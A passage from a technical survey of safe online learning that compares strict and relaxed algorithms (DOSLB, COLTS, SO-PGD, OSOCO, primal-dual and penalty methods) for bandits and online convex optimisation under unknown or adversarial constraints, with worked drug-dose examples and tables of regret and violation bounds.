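With Δ = 0.5 and u = 0.01, the learner has to move back 2% of the way if the slack is 0.5, and the patient misses 0.02 in all, twice the uncertainty. If the slack is 0.05, the learner has to move back 20% of the way, and the patient misses 0.11, eleven times the uncertainty.

The lower bound by Pacchiano and co-authors, mentioned earlier, means that no strict algorithm can avoid regret that grows with 1/Γ.

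The one-drug trial shows why. Suppose the learner starts from the zero dose and the best dose is 0.5, so that Δ = 0.5 and the slack equals the limit. The limit is 0.5 if a = 1 and 0.05 if a = 0.1. In both cases, after 10,000 readings at doses near 0.5 with a noise level of 1, a 95% interval for a extends about 0.039 to each side.

| | Limit 0.5, a = 1 | Limit 0.05, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict dose (upper end of the interval) | 0.48 | 0.36 |
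| Benefit missed per patient | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Relaxed dose (lower end of the interval) | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Excess over the limit per patient | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The same uncertainty about a gives the strict learner seven times as much regret when the slack is small, and this ratio approaches ten over longer trials. By the same argument as for the harsh and the mild drug, any strict rule has regret at least of order √T·Δ/Γ on such problems once T is large.

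The relaxed learner's excess hardly changes between the two cases, partly because it is measured in absolute terms. An excess of 0.03 is small compared with a limit of 0.5 but more than half of a limit of 0.05.

### The same method with and without the guarantee

DOSLB and Safe-LTS differ in more than how strictly they enforce the constraint, so comparing them does little to isolate what a learner loses by being strict. Gangrade and Saligrama's *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) allows a better comparison because it develops strict and relaxed versions of a single method, COLTS.

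COLTS adds random noise to the estimated benefit and score weights, then solves an ordinary linear program with the noisy weights. The noise is coupled, which means that the learner draws one random vector, scales it to the current uncertainty, adds it to the benefit weights and subtracts it from the weights of every limit. If the draw points far enough in the direction of the best mixture, that mixture looks better than it is and safe under all limits. With normal noise this happens in about 16% of draws, however many limits there are. If the learner drew separate noise for the benefit and for each of ten limits, all eleven would favour the best mixture in only about two out of a billion draws. The learner can make progress without this event, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of coupling. Still, in Gangrade and Saligrama's experiments the share of useful draws did fall as they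 added limits.

They describe three versions:

- S-COLTS is strict. It solves the noisy program and then mixes the solution with the known safe action until the result lies in the inner set, much as in directional optimism.
- E-COLTS is relaxed. It gives the solution of the noisy program as it is and adds a small amount of forced exploration. It assumes that some action has positive slack but need not know which.
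- R-COLTS is also relaxed. It draws the noise several times per round, on the order of log T times, and uses the draw with the highest value. It assumes only that a safe mixture exists.

All three have regret of order √(d³T), up to logarithms and the factors below. The relaxed versions also keep the total violation to this order, and S-COLTS has no violation. These bounds are a factor of √d larger than DOSLB's, in exchange for faster computation. R-COLTS solves only a few linear programs per round, while DOSLB requires solving an NP-hard problem.

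| Version | Factor on the regret | In the two-drug trial |
|---|---|---|
| S-COLTS | 1 + Δ/Γ of the given safe action | 5 from (0, 0), 3 from (1, 0) |
| E-COLTS | the smallest 1 + Δ/Γ of any action | 3 |
| R-COLTS | none | 1 |

The last column uses the true weights. Giving no treatment has a reward gap of 2 and a slack of 0.5, so its factor is 5. The full dose of the first drug has the same slack but a gap of only 1, so its factor is 3. No other mixture has a factor below 3, because each 0.1 of the limit left unused reduces the benefit by at least 0.2.

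Suppose the doctors know a safe action with Δ = 0.5 and Γ = 0.05, and the region also contains an action with Δ = 0.5 and Γ = 0.5 that they don't know about. The factor is 11 for S-COLTS and 2 for E-COLTS. S-COLTS would also have a factor of 2 if the doctors had known the better action, so the increase from 2 to 11 comes from the poor starting point. Even with the best possible start, the factor would be 2, compared with 1 for R-COLTS.

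These are factors in upper bounds, and actual regret may differ by less. The bound for E-COLTS also has a term of order d/Γ⁴. Ignoring constants, this term for two drugs is 32 at a slack of 0.5 and 320,000 at a slack of 0.05, so the guarantee is useless in a trial of 10,000 patients if every action has little slack.

A small slack also hurts S-COLTS if the learner knows that an action is safe but not by how much, because it must first repeat that action until it knows the slack to within a factor of two. Under the paper's stopping rule, with one limit, a noise level of 1 and a failure probability of 5%, this takes about 720 patients when the slack is 0.5 and about 79,000 when it is 0.05. With the smaller slack, a learner in a trial of 10,000 patients would never get past this phase, and with Δ = 0.5 it would lose 5,000. If the safe action is to give nothing, the slack equals the limit and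 the learner can skip the phase.

According to Gangrade and Saligrama, S-COLTS and R-COLTS matched or outperformed earlier methods in simulations and scaled much better to large problems.

### A simulation with two drugs

Gangrade and colleagues tested DOSLB against Safe-LTS on the two-drug problem in 30 runs of 10,000 rounds each. The noise variance was 0.1, and Safe-LTS received (0, 0) as its safe action.

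| After 10,000 rounds | DOSLB | Safe-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | about 0 in most runs, about 100 in rare ones | over 7,000 |
| Total violation | about 800 | about 0 |

The paper gives the regret of Safe-LTS as 3,000 in the main text but over 7,000 in the appendix. The appendix figure must be right. The appendix also gives the net violation of Safe-LTS as about −3,000, so the algorithm left about 3,000 units of the limit unused. In this problem, each unused unit reduces the benefit by at least two units, so the regret cannot be below about 6,000. The main text probably quotes the unused limit by mistake. The paper also describes DOSLB's violation as nearly four times smaller than the regret of Safe-LTS, which matches the 3,000 figure. With 7,000, the ratio is about nine.

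DOSLB behaved much as the theory predicts. Most runs had fewer than 100 wrong bets, although the proven bound, with the constants from the paper's appendix, is larger than the 10,000 rounds played. If the excess falls like 1/√t, a total of 800 over those rounds means an excess of about 4/√t in round t, which drops below 0.05 after 6,400 rounds. In the simulation, the total violation beyond a tolerance of 0.05 nearly stopped growing after about 5,000 rounds.

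The regret of Safe-LTS is harder to attribute to strictness. A strict learner that stayed as far below the limit as DOSLB went above it would leave 800 of the limit unused, and if it gave the full dose of the first drug, its regret would be 1,600. The regret of Safe-LTS was more than four times that. Gangrade and colleagues attribute this to its inner set expanding slowly, while the outer set of DOSLB shrinks quickly toward the safe region. The starting point is probably part of the reason too. Near (0, 0) the score hardly depends on the weights, so Safe-LTS learns little from its early readings, whereas DOSLB starts with large doses and gets informative readings.

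The test was also small. It compared DOSLB with a single strict method, on a problem chosen for the paper that introduced DOSLB. Wrong corners are clearly bad in this example, which suits DOSLB, and with one unknown limit and two drugs the algorithm still needs little computation. However, the safe start had a slack of 0.5, the largest this problem permits, which helps the strict method. A fairer test of how much strictness hurts performance would run S-COLTS and R-COLTS on several problems with small and large slack.

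### Zero net violation after a fixed time

Some algorithms called "pessimistic" are not strict. Chen and colleagues use "pessimistic-optimistic" for methods that choose from the inner set, but Xin Liu and co-authors used the same term in 2021 for an algorithm with a guarantee on net violation. If the learner knows a lower bound on the problem's slack, as they assume, their algorithm's net violation is at most zero from some round onward, and that round does not depend on the horizon T.

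A learner can achieve this by aiming slightly below the limit, so that later rounds offset early violations. In the earlier trial with one drug, a = 0.5 and a limit of 0.25, suppose the first 100 patients exceed the limit by 0.1 each, for a net violation of 10. If the learner then aims for a score of 0.24, the net violation falls by 0.01 per patient. It reaches zero after 1,000 more patients and stays below zero if the learner continues in this way.

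But the first 100 patients had too high a dose, and the total violation stays at 10. Unlike a strict guarantee, this one also allows doses above the limit after patient 1,100. By patient 5,000 the learner has built up 39 of slack, so it could give the next 156 patients the full dose, which exceeds the limit by 0.25, without the net violation rising above zero.

Chen and colleagues leave open whether a learner could combine the two approaches, starting with doubly optimistic play to gain information quickly and then switching to persistently pessimistic play to make up for the early violations. Later caution could offset those violations only under a net measure, where rounds below the limit cancel rounds above it.

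## Adversarial losses with unknown linear constraints

In the two-drug trial, the same mixture was best throughout. In online convex optimisation, an adversary picks a new convex loss function fₜ for each round and may base it on all the learner's earlier actions. The learner plays xₜ, incurs the loss fₜ(xₜ) and only then sees fₜ, so nobody can identify the best fixed safe action until the adversary has chosen all T functions.

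In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints*, Chaudhary and Kalathil (2021) give electricity networks as an example. An operator managing demand must respect limits on line flow and voltage, and these limits depend on line parameters the operator typically does not know.

If the learner knew the safe set, it could use projected gradient descent. After each round it takes a step against the slope of the latest loss function, with step size η. If the step leaves the safe set, the learner moves to the nearest point inside. Suppose the slopes are at most G and no action lies further than L from the origin. Then the squared distance to the best safe action falls in each round by at least 2η times that round's regret, minus η²G². This distance is at most 4L² at the start, so the total regret is at most

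4L²/(2η) + ηG²T/2,

and the choice η = 2L/(G√T) turns this into 2LG√T. With L = G = 1 and a million rounds, that is 2,000. The argument holds for every sequence of losses, but the learner needs to know the set onto which it projects.

### SO-PGD: explore first, then optimise

Chaudhary and Kalathil describe SO-PGD (Safe Online Projected Gradient Descent) as the first algorithm for this problem with a proven regret bound and no violation in any round. It requires a safe starting point whose constraint value is known, and it runs in two phases.

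For the first N rounds, SO-PGD ignores the losses and only collects readings of the constraint. In each of these rounds it plays a mixture of the safe action, with weight 1 − γ, and a random vector of length at most 1, with weight γ. The random vector is needed because repeating the safe action would reveal only that action's constraint value, not the weights behind it. Every such mixture is safe if γ is the slack divided by the largest possible size of the constraint weights. With a slack of 0.25 and weights of size at most 1, a quarter of each exploratory action is random.

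After round N, the algorithm estimates the weights by least squares, computes the inner set, and runs projected gradient descent on it for the remaining rounds. It never updates the inner set.

Chaudhary and Kalathil split the regret into three parts:

- Exploration ignores the losses, so each of its N rounds can cost a constant amount, which makes order N in total.
- Gradient descent on the inner set costs order √T compared with the best action in that set.
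- The best safe action may lie outside the inner set. After N readings the gap is of order 1/√N, and the learner pays for it in up to T rounds, which makes order T/√N.

A longer exploration phase raises the first part and lowers the third. For a million rounds, without constants:

| Exploration rounds N | Cost of exploring | Remaining error, T/√N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
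| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 103,200 |

The two terms are equal when N = T/√N, which gives N = T^(2/3). For T = 1,000,000, each term is then 10,000, while √T is 1,000. Their sum is smallest at a slightly smaller N, but that minimum is still of order T^(2/3).

This bound also depends on the slack. Random vectors with weight γ give readings whose precision is proportional to γ, so the bound's third part grows like one over the slack. The theorem also requires a minimum horizon proportional to one over the sixth power of the slack, so halving the slack makes the minimum horizon 64 times longer.

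Chaudhary and Kalathil simulated their algorithm on a square safe set for a million rounds, with 10,000 rounds of exploration. All actions stayed inside the square. Regret divided by T^(2/3) settled at about 20 for linear losses and about 4 for quadratic ones, which gives total regret of about 200,000 and 40,000. These runs show that the algorithm has T^(2/3) regret in practice, but not that every strict learner must. Chaudhary and Kalathil left open whether a better rate is possible without further assumptions.

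Earlier results for linear bandits did not settle the adversarial case. The first strict algorithms for that problem had √T regret if the learner knew a lower bound on the distance between the best action and the edge of the safe set, and T^(2/3) regret otherwise. Chaudhary and Kalathil point out that assuming this knowledge makes no sense when an adversary chooses the losses, because the best action depends on future losses.

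### OSOCO line by line

Hutchinson and colleagues closed the gap with an algorithm called OSOCO (Optimistically Safe Online Convex Optimisation). It starts from the zero action, which is safe with slack b_min, the smallest of the known limits. A learner that knows a different safe action and its constraint value can shift the problem to put that action at zero.

OSOCO runs in phases. Inside it works an ordinary online learner, here called the proposer, which chooses actions without regard to safety. The algorithm does the following:

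1. At the start of a phase, it estimates the constraint weights by least squares from all readings so far and computes the inner set and the outer set.
2. It starts the proposer afresh, with the outer set as its set of permitted actions.
3. In each round it takes an action x̃ₜ from the proposer.
4. It finds the largest fraction γₜ between 0 and 1 for which γₜ·x̃ₜ lies in the inner set, and plays xₜ = γₜ·x̃ₜ.
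5. It observes the loss function and a noisy reading of the constraint at xₜ, and passes the loss function to the proposer.
6. It ends the phase when the determinant of the matrix V, which summarises how much the readings reveal across all directions, has doubled.

After 100 readings in the one-drug trial, the inner set ran from 0 to 0.41 and the outer set from 0 to 0.64. If the proposer picks 0.6, OSOCO scales this by 0.68 and gives 0.41. If the proposer picks 0.3, OSOCO gives 0.3, so staying safe adds no loss in that round.

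Step 5 requires the learner to see the whole loss function, because the proposer must compute the loss at its own choice of 0.6, a dose nobody received. If the learner saw only the loss of the dose it gave, the proposer could not compute this.

The fourth step scales x̃ₜ instead of moving it to the nearest point of the inner set, as projected gradient descent would. Scaling has a different purpose, as an example with two drugs shows. Suppose the score is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ with a limit of 0.5. The learner knows that a₁ = 0.5 but only that a₂ lies between −1.5 and 2.5, and the proposer picks (1, 1).

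| | Action played | Amount of the second drug |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest point of the inner set | (0.81, 0.04) | 0.04 |
| Scaled towards zero | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.17 |

Both actions are safe for every plausible a₂. The nearest point contains almost none of the second drug, so its reading hardly depends on a₂. The scaled action keeps the proportions of the proposal, and its reading gives about 19 times as much information about a₂. If the proposer keeps choosing mixtures with a lot of the second drug, OSOCO can soon determine whether they are safe.

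The algorithm runs in phases because the proposer's guarantee holds for a fixed set of permitted actions. Each restart discards what the proposer has learned about the losses, so restarts must be few. The determinant can double only about d·log T times, which limits the number of phases. The proven maximum is 4d·log T phases, or 110 for two drugs and a million rounds.

The outer set is generally not convex, so projected gradient descent cannot be the proposer. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest using Hedge, for example, which puts a weight on every point of a fine grid and shrinks the weights of points with high losses. This is impractical in many dimensions. Their faster version slightly enlarges the outer set so that it becomes a union of 2d convex pieces, runs gradient descent in each, and uses Hedge to choose among the pieces. It needs only 2d projections per round, but its regret is of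 order d^(3/2)·√T instead of d·√T, up to logarithms.

### The cost of safety

With probability at least 1 − 2δ, OSOCO never breaks the constraint and

regret ≤ (4DG/b_min)·β·√(3dT·log T) + C·√(4dT·log T) + 2DG·√(2T·log(1/δ)).

Here D bounds the diameter of the action set, G is the steepest slope of a loss, β is the radius of the confidence set, and C measures the quality of the proposer. Hutchinson and colleagues get the bound by comparing the action played with the proposal, and the proposal with the best safe action:

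regret = Σ (fₜ(xₜ) − fₜ(x̃ₜ)) + Σ (fₜ(x̃ₜ) − fₜ(x*)).

They call the first sum the cost of safety. The second is the optimistic regret, which the learner would have if it played the proposals unchanged and accepted the violations.

The optimistic regret is the easier part to bound. As long as the confidence sets hold, the outer set contains every safe action, so the proposer competes with the best safe action in every phase. Its regret in a phase of length τ is at most C·√τ, which adds up to at most C·√(MT) over M phases, and M is only of order d·log T.

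For the cost of safety, let w be the confidence width of the proposal. The proposal is in the outer set, so its lowest plausible score is at most the limit b, and its highest is at most b + 2w. Scaling an action by a fraction scales both its estimated score and its width by the same fraction. The fraction b/(b + 2w) is therefore always small enough to bring the highest plausible score down to b. OSOCO picks the largest fraction that works, so γₜ is at least this large, and rearranging gives

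1 − γₜ ≤ 2·w(xₜ)/b_min.

The proof works because the width on the right is that of the action played, which is where the learner gets its readings. When staying safe adds a lot of loss, OSOCO is playing an action with a wide confidence interval, and the reading from that round narrows the interval. The elliptic potential lemma then bounds the sum of the widths by order √T, up to logarithms. Since a loss changes by at most G times the distance moved, the total extra loss from staying safe has the same order.

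The factor 1/b_min is the same slack factor that strict learners in linear bandits cannot avoid.

The constants in the bound are large. For the two-dimensional problem on which Hutchinson and colleagues tested OSOCO, the bound's first term is about 310,000 at 10,000 rounds, which exceeds the maximum possible loss of about 290,000. At a million rounds, the term is 3.8 million and the maximum loss is 29 million, so the bound becomes useful only at long horizons.

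### Why separate exploration caused the older rate

SO-PGD and OSOCO give the same safety guarantee under the same assumptions, but they use their constraint readings differently. Over a million rounds, SO-PGD narrows its confidence width to about 1/100 in the first 10,000 and keeps it there, because it doesn't use the readings from the remaining 990,000. The errors over those remaining rounds add up to about 9,900. If the width kept shrinking like 1/√t, the total error would be only about 2,000.

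The exploration phase also adds regret because its actions serve only to learn the constraint. OSOCO has no such phase. Its proposer picks actions that look good under the losses, and playing scaled versions of them keeps providing constraint measurements in those directions, so OSOCO learns the constraint and lowers the loss in the same rounds.

Any method that loses a constant amount in each of N exploration rounds and then freezes its inner set must trade off N against T/√N, so the best order it can reach is T^(2/3). That limit comes from the two-phase design. Sridharan and Yoo also independently reached √T for linear constraints, and their approach shows where that rate can fail.

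### Penalties instead of estimates

Relaxed algorithms for this kind of problem mostly do not estimate the constraint, because they grew out of work on known constraints. According to *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2024), early papers assumed that the learner knew the constraint but allowed violations, because projecting onto a complicated set in every round takes a lot of computation. Mehrdad Mahdavi and co-authors proved √T regret with T^(3/4) violation for this setting in 2012.

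The standard tool is the primal-dual method, which adjusts the action and a penalty on violations together. A simplified version for the one-drug trial, with a = 0.5 and a limit of 0.25, shows how it works. The learner keeps a running total Q of the excesses, which falls after cautious rounds but never below zero. In each round it raises or lowers the dose according to

V·(gain in benefit per unit of dose) − Q·(rise in score per unit of dose) = V − 0.5·Q,

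where V is a weight that the designer chooses. The dose goes up as long as Q is below 2V and down when Q is above it, so it can settle at 0.5 only once Q is about 2V. But Q reaches 2V only if earlier patients exceeded the limit by about that much in sum. A usual choice is V = √T. For 10,000 patients this makes V = 100 and the net violation about 200.

The method therefore relies on violating the constraint, since the excess sets the penalty. A smaller V reduces the violation but also weakens the response to the losses. With V = 1, the net violation would be about 2, and each loss would move the dose only a hundredth as far as before.

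Hao Yu, Michael Neely and Xiaohan Wei proved in 2017 that such a method has √T expected regret and √T expected violation when each round's constraint is a random draw from a fixed distribution. Hutchinson and colleagues also adapt OSOCO to random constraints. They treat each draw as the average constraint plus noise, which turns the problem into the one OSOCO already solves.

| | Primal-dual methods | OSOCO |
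|---|---|---|
| Constraints | convex | linear |
| What the learner sees after acting | usually the whole constraint function | only its value at the action played |
| Safe action | often assumed to exist | known, with its average constraint value |
| Expected regret | √T | √T, up to logarithms |
| Expected violation | √T in sum over all rounds (net) | none in any round |

Of the two methods in the table, OSOCO needs less feedback and gives a stronger guarantee, but it handles only linear constraints and must know a safe starting point. When the constraints are random, its guarantee covers only the average constraint, so the learner may still break the one drawn in a given round.

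To get a guarantee in expectation, Hutchinson and colleagues must account for the rare runs in which the confidence set misses the true weights. Such a run could exceed the limit by enough to push the average over it. They therefore tighten the limit by b_min/T and make δ so small that these runs add no more than that amount to the average. In the one-drug trial with 10,000 patients, the limit drops from 0.25 to 0.249975, and δ becomes about six in a million. The tighter limit reduces the total benefit over the trial by at most two units. The smaller δ makes the noise term in the confidence radius about 24% larger than it is at δ = 1%.

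When the constraint is fixed, the algorithm that guarantees safety only on average is more cautious than the one that guarantees it with 99% probability, because it runs the strict algorithm with a tiny failure probability and adds an allowance for failures.

### A simulation with fixed and random constraints

Hutchinson and colleagues compared the methods on a two-variable problem inside the unit disc. In each round they drew a random target with both coordinates between −1 and 0, and the loss was three times the squared distance to it. The constraint was −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8. If the targets average (−0.5, −0.5), that point is the best action without the constraint, but it exceeds the limit by 0.2. The best safe action is (−0.4, −0.4).

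Hutchinson and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times. The primal-dual method of Yu, Neely and Wei, with its usual setting V = √T, had the lowest regret but sizeable violation. The two versions of OSOCO had the next lowest regret. Neither broke the fixed constraint at all, and on average neither broke the random ones. Hutchinson and colleagues also ran the primal-dual method with V at a hundredth of its usual value, to keep its violation very small. With that setting, both it and SO-PGD had substantial regret, higher than OSOCO's.

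The relaxed method's regret is low partly because regret is measured here against the best safe action. A learner that ignored the limit and always played (−0.5, −0.5) would beat that action by 0.06 per round, so its regret would be negative, while its violation would grow by 0.2 per round. It is more informative to compare the methods with almost no violation, and OSOCO did best among these.

The problem suited it, though, because there was little noise and the safe start had a slack of 0.8, which keeps the added loss from staying safe small. With a slack of 0.05 the methods might well rank differently, but the paper doesn't test this.

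### Constraints revealed after the action

The constraints so far were fixed or had a fixed average. In the hardest version, an adversary chooses a new convex constraint function gₜ in every round and reveals it only after the learner has acted. An adversary that sees the action first can always pick a constraint that rules it out. *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) concludes that the learner cannot be expected to satisfy such constraints in every round. To guarantee that it never violates one, the learner must know in advance an action that will satisfy all future constraints, and stay near it.

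Even the relaxed guarantee depends on the benchmark. Mannor and co-authors' impossibility result of 2009, which concerns benchmarks that satisfy the constraints only on average, has a simple explanation. Suppose 5,000 patients gain a benefit equal to their dose x, and the constraint function in these rounds is gₜ(x) = x. Another 5,000 patients follow who gain nothing, and the adversary chooses between two continuations:

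- If gₜ(x) = −x for the second half, the full dose satisfies the constraint on average, and the benchmark earns 5,000.
- If gₜ(x) = x for the second half too, only the zero dose satisfies it, and nothing can offset the violations of the first half.

The learner sees the same first half in both cases. If it gives full doses during that half, it has a violation of 5,000 in the second case, and if it gives nothing, it has a regret of 5,000 in the first. Half doses lead to a regret of 2,500 in the first case or a violation of 2,500 in the second. If the benchmark must satisfy the constraint in every round, it has to be the zero dose in both cases, and the conflict between regret and violation disappears.

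#### An exponential penalty

When some action satisfies every round's constraint, Sinha and Vaze achieved √T regret with total violation of order √T·log T. Michael Neely and Hao Yu achieved √T for both regret and violation in 2017, but only if some action kept a positive slack in every round, and their bounds grow as that slack shrinks. Without that slack condition, the best violation bound for convex losses before Sinha and Vaze was T^(3/4).

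Sinha and Vaze also use a penalty, with two changes. The running total counts only excesses, so cautious rounds do not reduce it, and the weight on the constraint grows exponentially with this total. After rescaling the functions, the learner takes a gradient step on

fₜ(x) + λ·e^(λQ)·max(0, gₜ(x)), with λ = 1/(2√T).

The penalty weight reaches 1, the same as the weight of the loss, when Q is 2√T·ln(2√T). For 10,000 rounds this is about 1,060 in rescaled units. The learner mostly follows the losses below that level, while the constraint dominates somewhat above it. The logarithm in the violation bound comes from this threshold.

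If the slopes and the diameter multiply to 1, the theorem limits the regret over 10,000 rounds to 202 and the total violation to about 4,240, out of a possible 10,000. Both bounds grow at the same rate up to a logarithmic factor, but that factor and the constants make the violation bound about twenty times the regret bound. When every loss function is strongly convex (curved everywhere by at least a fixed amount), the regret bound drops to order log T.

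Sinha and Vaze tried the method on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. The constraint required the model to assign a high fraud probability to each fraudulent transaction, and the learner found out whether a transaction was fraudulent only after making its prediction. Starting from random weights, the model reached an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The model was a neural network, so the functions were not convex and the theorem does not cover the result.

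#### Using the shape of the feasible set

If the learner can see the whole constraint function, it can use that information more precisely than an exponential penalty does. After t rounds it knows exactly which actions have satisfied every constraint so far. The set of these actions, Sₜ, can only shrink, and it always contains the benchmark. Vaze and Sinha's 2025 method takes a gradient step on the latest loss and then projects onto Sₜ. Its regret is of order √T, by much the same argument as for a known set.

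With a single variable, the learner's total violation doesn't grow with T. Suppose the constraints are upper limits on a dose between 0 and 1. The learner always stays below the lowest limit so far, so it can exceed a new limit by no more than that limit shrinks the permitted range. These amounts add up to at most 1 over any number of rounds. On the same kind of problem, Sinha and Vaze's exponential penalty can have violation of order √T·log T.

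With two variables, the set can shrink in many directions, so the total violation is harder to control. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) proves that it is at most of order T^(1/3). Suppose a new constraint cuts off the current action, leaving it at distance p from the new set, and let w be the width of the old set along the edge of the cut.

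- The cut removes at least a triangle with base w and height p, so the area falls by at least pw/2.
- The perimeter falls by at least √(p² + w²/4) − w/2.

A narrow cut shortens the perimeter by an amount proportional to the distance p. Since the perimeter is finite, all narrow cuts together add only a constant to the violation. A wide cut barely changes the perimeter but removes a lot of area, and the product of the lost area and the lost perimeter is at least a constant times p³. Both losses have finite sums over all rounds, so by Hölder's inequality the distances p for wide cuts sum to at most order T^(1/3).

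For 10,000 rounds and the same scale as before, their theorem limits the violation to about 76, compared with 4,240 for the exponential penalty. Balasundaram and colleagues conjecture that the true bound for two variables is a constant. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) studies how much violation an adversary can force on this type of method.

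For more than two variables, the worst-case guarantee for √T regret remains a violation of order √T·log T. A learner can get below it by accepting more regret. Sinha and Vaze proved this in 2025 with an algorithm whose regret is of order √(dT) + T^β and whose violation is of order d·T^(1−β), where the designer chooses β. For d = 2 and a million rounds, without constants and logarithms:

| β | Regret | Total violation |
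|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| 2/3 | 11,400 | 200 |
| 3/4 | 33,000 | 63 |

The tradeoff in the table does not apply to every algorithm. In two dimensions, the projection method combines regret of the order in the first row with violation of the order in the second. It also needs much less computation, since the algorithm behind the table takes on the order of T^d operations per round, which is 10¹² here.

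Nobody has proved that √T violation is necessary in low dimensions. Sinha and Vaze show that an adversary can force both regret and violation to order √T, but their construction needs at least as many variables as rounds. With fewer variables, the best lower bound that Balasundaram and colleagues cite is √T for the regret and √d for the violation, where d is the number of variables. The √T bound for a single unknown number does not apply here because it depends on noisy readings, and this learner sees each constraint exactly. Adversarial constraints make it impossible to guarantee zero violation, but in one or two dimensions the learner can keep violation far lower than it can with noisy readings.

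#### A share of the benchmark

Other work compares the learner with a demanding benchmark but guarantees only part of that benchmark's reward. *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner with K actions that sees only the reward and constraint costs of the action it takes. The constraint costs lie between −1 and 1, and the limit is 0. The benchmark is the best strategy that ignores the constraints.

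Their learner gets a share ρ/(1+ρ) of the benchmark's reward, minus order √T, with net violation of order √T. The number ρ is the smallest slack that the safest action has in any round. The share comes from a simple mixture. A learner that takes the safest action with probability 1/(1+ρ), and any other strategy the rest of the time, has an expected cost of at most

−ρ/(1+ρ) + 1·ρ/(1+ρ) = 0

in every round, whatever the adversary does. With ρ = 0.25 the guaranteed share is 20%, with ρ = 1 it is half, and with ρ = 0 it is nothing. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had proved that no algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

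For random constraints, the same algorithm has √T regret against the best strategy that is safe on average. It resembles OSOCO without the scaling step. It runs a learner for adversarial rewards on an outer set that it keeps re-estimating, and plays the learner's choices directly instead of shrinking them into the inner set. It needs neither a known safe action nor slack, and its regret has no factor of one over the slack, but its net violation is of order √T.

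## When a safe start teaches nothing

OSOCO learns about an action it may not yet play by playing a smaller amount of it. For a drug, this works because the side effects of a small dose help predict those of a large one. But some choices have no smaller version. A surgeon either operates or doesn't, and a vaccine may come in a single strength. A learner that must never break the constraint can then lose a fixed amount in every round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T.

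### Two separate treatments

Suppose a trial compares two treatments, with the same limit of 0.25 on the average side-effect score. The doctors know that treatment A has an average benefit of 0.5 and an average side-effect score of 0.05. Treatment B is new and has an average benefit of 0.9, but nobody knows its side effects. If its average side-effect score is 0.15, B is safe and everyone should get it.

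A strict learner almost never finds out whether B is harmful. Until the first patient gets B, the data look the same whether B scores 0.15 (harmful) or 0.75 (harmless), so the learner is equally likely to ever try B in either case. A single use of a harmful B breaks the constraint, so a learner with a failure probability of 1% may try it in at most 1% of runs. It therefore also stays with A in at least 99% of runs when B is harmless. In those runs it misses 0.4 of benefit per patient, which is 4,000 over 10,000 patients and 400,000 over a million.

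This argument holds however much slack A has, and here the slack is 0.2, most of the limit. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, trace the problem to the arms being unlinked, so that readings of A carry no information about B. Their strict algorithm assumes that the action set is star-convex around the safe action, meaning that the learner can also play every point on the straight line from the safe action to any other action. A continuous range of doses has this property, unlike a choice between two treatments. The menu of doses in steps of 0.1 lacked it too, but there a single number, *a*, determined all the scores, so readings at 0.4 still helped the learner judge 0.5.

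A relaxed learner tries B at once, because B is in the outer set as long as it might be safe. In this example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the confidence width after n readings is √(2·ln T/n). If B is harmless, it stays in the outer set, everyone gets it, and the regret is zero. If B scores 0.75, it exceeds the limit by 0.5, so it drops out once the width falls below 0.5. In a trial of 10,000, that takes about 74 patients and the total violation is about 37. In a trial of a million, it takes about 111 patients and the total violation is about 55. Chen and colleagues proved logarithmic bounds of this kind on both regret and total violation for safe bandits with any finite number of arms.

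The worst case for the relaxed learner is a treatment that is only slightly unsafe. If B exceeds the limit by 0.043, the learner needs the whole trial of 10,000 patients to detect this, and the total violation reaches about 430. Over a million patients, the worst case is about 5,300. The worst-case violation grows like √T, up to a logarithmic factor, while the strict learner's loss grows like T.

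### An algorithm for any kind of constraint

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo ask when a safe start is enough for strict learning in general. In each round, the learner sees a context, such as a patient's age and history, and picks an action. It then sees the whole loss function, with losses between 0 and 1, and gets a noisy reading of the constraint at the chosen action. An action is safe if its constraint value is at most 0. In the trial, this value is the average score minus 0.25. The learner doesn't know the constraint function, but it knows a class of functions that contains it.

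The algorithm uses two components, called oracles because any method with the right guarantee will do:

- The regression oracle predicts the constraint value of each action played. Its squared errors must add up to at most a known bound R. For linear constraints with d unknown weights, R is of order d·log T, and for a class of N functions it is of order log N.
- The learning oracle receives a set of permitted actions in each round and returns a probability distribution over them. The set may change every time. The oracle must have low regret compared with the best action that was permitted in every round.

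The learning oracle plays the same role as OSOCO's proposer, but it needs no restarts when the set changes. Sridharan and Yoo prove that a suitable oracle exists whenever the losses are learnable without constraints. Their general proof doesn't construct the oracle, but for linear losses they give an explicit version based on gradient descent.

Each round then runs as follows:

1. The learner keeps every function in the class whose values are close enough to the regression oracle's past predictions, with squared differences that add up to at most R.
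2. It forms the outer set and the inner set from the remaining functions.
3. The learning oracle proposes a distribution over the outer set.
4. A map turns this proposal into a distribution over the inner set.
5. The learner draws its action from the new distribution, plays it and passes the feedback to the oracles.

Every action is safe as long as the true constraint function is among the remaining candidates. For linear constraints, the map can be the scaling step of OSOCO. With treatments A and B, the inner set contains only A, so the map turns every proposal into A.

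### Safe play must be cheap or informative

How much the map costs depends on two things: the extra loss of the safe action compared with the proposal, and the information the safe action provides. Sridharan and Yoo measure information by the width of an action, here the largest difference between the values that two remaining functions assign to it. They then define, for any positive number κ,

V = (extra loss of the action played) − κ·(width of the action played).

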